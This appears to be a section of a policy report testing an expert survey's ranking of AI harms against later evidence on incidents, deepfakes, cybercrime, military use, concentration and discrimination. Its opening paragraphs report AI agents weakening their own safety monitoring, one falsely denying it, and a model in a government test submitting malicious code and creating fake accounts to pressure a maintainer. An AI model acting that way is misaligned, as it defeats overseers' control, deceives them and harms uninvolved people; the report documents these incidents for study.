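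OpenAI described two more cases on 20 October, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026).

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off some safeguards for the test. The institute says no harm resulted. Its paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real and unrelated person.

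These cases are more serious than a deleted database because they reached a government's systems and someone who had never chosen to use the agent, though the known damage was limited. The nineteen published cases can't be compared with 2024 or 2025 because no similar list exists for those years, and part of the apparent rise must come from OpenAI's decision to disclose.

The Scientific Panel had already written in July that evidence was "accumulating" of agents violating instructions, and that no reliable methods existed for controlling highly autonomous systems. It did not say how many of these cases fell within the survey period. Progress in AI had also sped up again. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential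 RSI in 2027*).

### Did the experts underrate these harms?

Experts may have ranked area e low because most of them did not foresee how quickly agents would improve. Three-quarters expected faster technical change, but relatively few worried about what more capable systems might do unprompted. Within 18 months, the tasks agents could complete grew from five minutes to several hours, and about six months later, an agent breached a government portal.

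The other reading is that respondents answered the question as asked, including its deadline. Before that deadline, autonomous systems caused inconvenience and produced some frightening laboratory results, but caused no known harm on the scale of AI-assisted fraud or war. The evidence favours this second reading on the severity of harm. Respondents were less accurate about how widespread harm would be, which OSET's wording also covered, because accidents with agents almost certainly became more common as more people used agents.

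Nobody can tell how many respondents reasoned this way, because an expert who had never thought about agents would have given the same low number.

For policy, the ranking's 18-month horizon matters more than who was right. The Advisory Body published the ranking in September 2024, and a government that began drafting a law then might have brought it into force around the time of the Medicare breach. A ranking that covers only 18 months is a poor guide to laws that take two years to write, and the Advisory Body doesn't seem to have used it as one. In its report for the United Nations, it named the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems as a possible reason to create a stronger international agency, and it warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late.

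## Did the harms that worried experts most become worse?

The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, includes these figures and also shows a steep rise in monthly incident counts from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Better evidence exists for some types of harm, and it mostly shows increases too. Fraud, sexual deepfakes and harm to chatbot users grew during the survey period. Nobody has the data to tell whether discrimination and State surveillance became worse.

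### Why incident counts rise

A count of incidents can rise because more people use AI, because each use does more harm, or because journalists report a larger share of cases. Only the last is a distortion, because OSET asked about total harm, so an increase caused by wider use of AI still counts.

Nobody can tell how much each of the three contributed to the increase. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled between August 2024 and October 2025, much faster than incidents rose, so growing use could explain all of it. But in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny. Atherton also says that journalists cover only some incidents, and that not all of those reach the database.

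Human editors check every entry in the AI Incident Database, which makes its records more reliable than the OECD's but tilts them towards English-language news and prominent cases. The OECD uses software to gather news in many languages and finds far more incidents. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this could happen without any drop in harm if news about AI products and investment grew faster.

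One source that doesn't depend on journalists is a survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey. The share of businesses reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those businesses, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So incidents became more frequent at affected companies without affecting a larger share of companies, though the rise in frequency is based on a small group.

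The totals also combine harms that rose with harms that fell. Researchers at MIT FutureTech used a language model to sort the AI Incident Database by type of harm. Reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, according to Booth, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. The researchers have not fully validated the tool.

### Deepfakes in elections, fraud and sexual abuse

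More than 70 countries held or planned national elections in 2024, which helps explain why information integrity topped the experts' list. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a count of 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, but about ten of those twelve months came before the survey. One of the best-known cases also came before it, the automated calls in January 2024 that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay at home.

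Researchers who looked for an effect on election results found little. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed cases that the magazine *Wired* had collected. In half of them the makers did not intend to deceive, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reported in November 2024 that it had found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election. Such effects are hard to measure, so researchers could have missed a small one.

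Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 because of digital interference, the first such annulment in Europe. The ongoing dispute is largely about whether a social media platform amplified one candidate. The Scientific Panel writes elsewhere in its report that deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections, but it is more careful when it describes the cases, and acknowledges that experts disagree about them.

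Laboratory results are more worrying. In one experiment the Panel describes, a chatbot built to persuade moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. But outside a laboratory, someone first has to get voters to talk to the chatbot, and rival campaigns are also talking to those voters.

The evidence on fraud and impersonation is stronger. In March 2025 the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke out about swindlers who used deepfake videos of him to court his fans, mostly older women, and take their money. That August, after the American fabric retailer Joann went bankrupt, criminals ran convincing copies of its website to collect card details. Security experts said AI tools had made such copies much easier to produce. Stanford HAI describes both cases. The most famous deepfake fraud, in which the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues, happened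 in January 2024, so it belongs to the baseline.

The clearest trend is in sexual deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, identified 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The same charity collected both figures, and extra searching could hardly explain a rise of more than 260-fold. Realistic video is also arguably more serious than still images, so this harm became both more widespread and arguably more serious, the two changes OSET's question covered.

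An even larger wave of sexualized images, from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began in late December 2025, just outside the test period. Booth reports an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 of them an hour.

Information integrity therefore got worse, but mainly through fraud and sexual abuse. There is much less evidence of harm to elections, the threat that drew so much attention in 2024.

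### Cybercrime and other malicious use

AI developers see some of this crime directly, because criminals use their products. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal, using its coding agent to do work that would once have needed a team, had stolen data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000.

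In November 2025 Anthropic described a larger operation, in which attackers used the same tool to automate 80% to 90% of the work of breaking into their targets' systems. People stepped in only at a few decision points. This is probably the most striking cyberattack of the survey period, but it doesn't fit the harm area neatly, because OSET had asked about non-State actors and Anthropic attributed the attack to a group backed by the Chinese State.

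Developers can report only the misuse they catch, and they may catch more one year than the year before because their detection has improved.

Police figures have the opposite problem, since they cover many crimes but rarely record whether AI was used. Americans reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2024, a third more than in 2023. AI probably contributed, because it lets criminals write fluent messages in any language and clone voices cheaply. But losses were rising before these tools existed, and the FBI's total can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

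OSET's other example was terrorism, where there were only isolated cases of AI use. Las Vegas police said in January 2025 that the man who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel there had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. The Scientific Panel found that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs for biological and chemical weapons, but it could not say how large the risk is.

Malicious use clearly became more widespread. It is less clear that it became more severe, because criminals mostly used AI to speed up familiar kinds of attack. That may be changing. In April 2026, after the survey period, AI developers began using new models to search for weaknesses in widely used software, and within weeks the models had found flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades. The developers restricted access to those models because attackers could also use them to find flaws.

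### Military use and civilian harm

The use of AI in war had already grown sharply before OSET asked about it. In April 2024, a month before the survey, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published *'Lavender'*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham. Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that staff often spent about 20 seconds checking a target before a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently.

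The Associated Press later found that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had reached nearly 200 times its pre-war level by March 2024. Respondents rating armed conflict that May would have had similar news in mind. Because use was already so high, further growth is also harder to demonstrate.

Ukraine provides better evidence of change during the survey period. Developers there fitted drones with software that steers them through the last stretch of an attack, when jamming often cuts the pilot's connection. Bondar (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The higher hit rate makes the drones more lethal, but it doesn't show whether they kill more civilians, and better aim could even spare some.

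There is no public count of civilians killed in strikes that relied on AI. Armies rarely disclose how they chose a target, and when an officer approves a target suggested by AI, investigators may be unable to tell whether a mistake came from the officer or the AI. The use of AI in armed conflict had almost certainly become more widespread by November 2025, but it is unknown whether the harm also became more serious.

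The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, outside the test period. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, November 2026). The US military used Palantir's AI-enabled system to help strike targets in the war. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026.

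### Who owns the computers and the money

Investment in AI became much more concentrated during the survey period. American companies attracted about $285.9 billion in private AI investment in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures quoted by ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication. Stanford's figures for 2024 were $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion, so American investment grew from about 12 times China's to 23 times. These figures exclude state funding, which matters more in China, so the real gap is smaller.

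Computing power is at least as concentrated. The Scientific Panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had the remaining 10%. These figures cover only one year, so they don't show whether concentration is increasing, but spending suggests that it is. Capital investment by five American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) was roughly $150 billion in 2023 and is forecast to reach $770 billion in 2026.

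China gained on the United States by one measure, the number of notable AI models produced. Chinese organizations produced 35 in 2025 and American ones 59, compared with 15 and 40 in Stanford's count for the year before. The rest of the world produced only 13 in 2025, which does little to ease the concerns of respondents who feared for the global South.

OSET asked about inequality arising from control of AI. Concentration of control is a cause of that inequality, and the conditions that worried respondents clearly grew stronger. It is too early to measure the result, and there is no good evidence yet that this has made incomes or power more unequal. AI may even narrow skill gaps between workers doing the same task, as the Panel notes, while widening gaps between companies and between countries.

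### Discrimination and surveillance

Stanford HAI found that the standardized data needed to track fairness and privacy over time do not exist. Developers also seldom publish comparable test results. Stanford HAI checked seven leading models for results on nine safety and responsibility tests, including BBQ, a standard test for social bias. Only one model had results on more than two of the tests.

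The best evidence on discrimination therefore comes from experiments. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), at the University of Washington, took more than 500 real résumés, attached names that Americans associate with different races and genders, and had three language models match them to job descriptions. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in 11%. The experiment shows how biased software could affect applicants, but it did not measure how many employers were using such software or whether the bias was worse than in 2023.

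A lawsuit gives some idea of the possible scale. Derek Mobley says that screening software from the company Workday rejected him because of his age. Workday denies discriminating. In May 2025 a US judge allowed Mobley to seek out other applicants over 40 who might join the case. Most people whom such software rejects never learn why, so the fall in reported discrimination in 2025 is weak evidence that discrimination itself fell.

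Surveillance is even harder to track because States keep it secret. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and in September cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. The system had been running since 2022, so the harm was not new. In a newer example, *Axios* reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to search social media for foreign students who appeared to support Hamas, and would revoke their visas.

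The Scientific Panel plausibly concludes that AI has expanded the capacity to monitor whole populations, but this doesn't show how much that capacity has been used. For both areas, respondents' fears can be neither confirmed nor dismissed.

### The remaining six areas

The table gives one finding for each of the other areas. The estimates for human rights and jobs come from the Scientific Panel. The accuracy test is by Suzgun and colleagues (2025), as reported by Stanford HAI. The electricity figures come from the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025).

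| Harm area | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| m. Human rights violations | By a 2026 estimate, 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South had their images turned into sexual deepfakes | Not measurable |
| k. Inaccurate information in critical fields | In a 2025 test, newer models handled users' false beliefs correctly 62.6% of the time, older ones 52.5% | Mixed |
| d. Corporate use that harms customers | In November 2025, users and families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, four of them over suicides | Clearly worse |
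| i. Intellectual property violations | In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over pirated books | Mixed |
| n. Environmental harm | Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, after growing 12% a year for five years | Clearly worse |
| g. Harms to labour | By 2025, employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to others | Mixed |

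OSET's examples of corporate harm were "hyper-targeted advertising" and "AI-driven addictive products". The second proved partly right, since chatbots held some users' attention for hours a day. The more serious accusation is that chatbots agreed with delusions or suicidal thoughts when a friend would have called for help.

The Scientific Panel's main example is a 14-year-old American boy who had become attached to a chatbot character. He died in February 2024, before the survey, but his mother's lawsuit that October made the danger widely known. Adam Raine, 16, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The courts have not settled whether the chatbots caused these deaths, and people who are already unwell may use chatbots more. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users, or several hundred thousand people,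 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with. The verdict of "clearly worse" is based on the spread of alleged cases.

The evidence on whether harm from inaccurate information became worse is mixed, because newer models make fewer mistakes but far more people now consult them. About one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. Errors can be dangerous in languages with little training data. The Scientific Panel describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

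The Anthropic settlement covered about 500,000 books, but the company had downloaded the pirated copies before the survey period. The judge had also ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was fair use. Artists and publishers filed many more lawsuits during the period, but nobody can say whether violations increased until higher courts decide what counts as a violation.

The evidence that environmental harm became worse is stronger. Data centres' electricity use would rise by about 19% in 18 months if it grew at 12% a year, and the growth of AI has since pushed demand up faster. These figures cover all data centres, not only those that run AI, and the damage depends on how each country generates its power.

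The decline in employment among young Americans began in late 2022, so part of it came before the survey. Danish researchers found that AI had almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Some companies also blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Labour ranked 12th of the 14 areas, and the evidence up to November 2025 gives little reason to think respondents should have placed it much higher.
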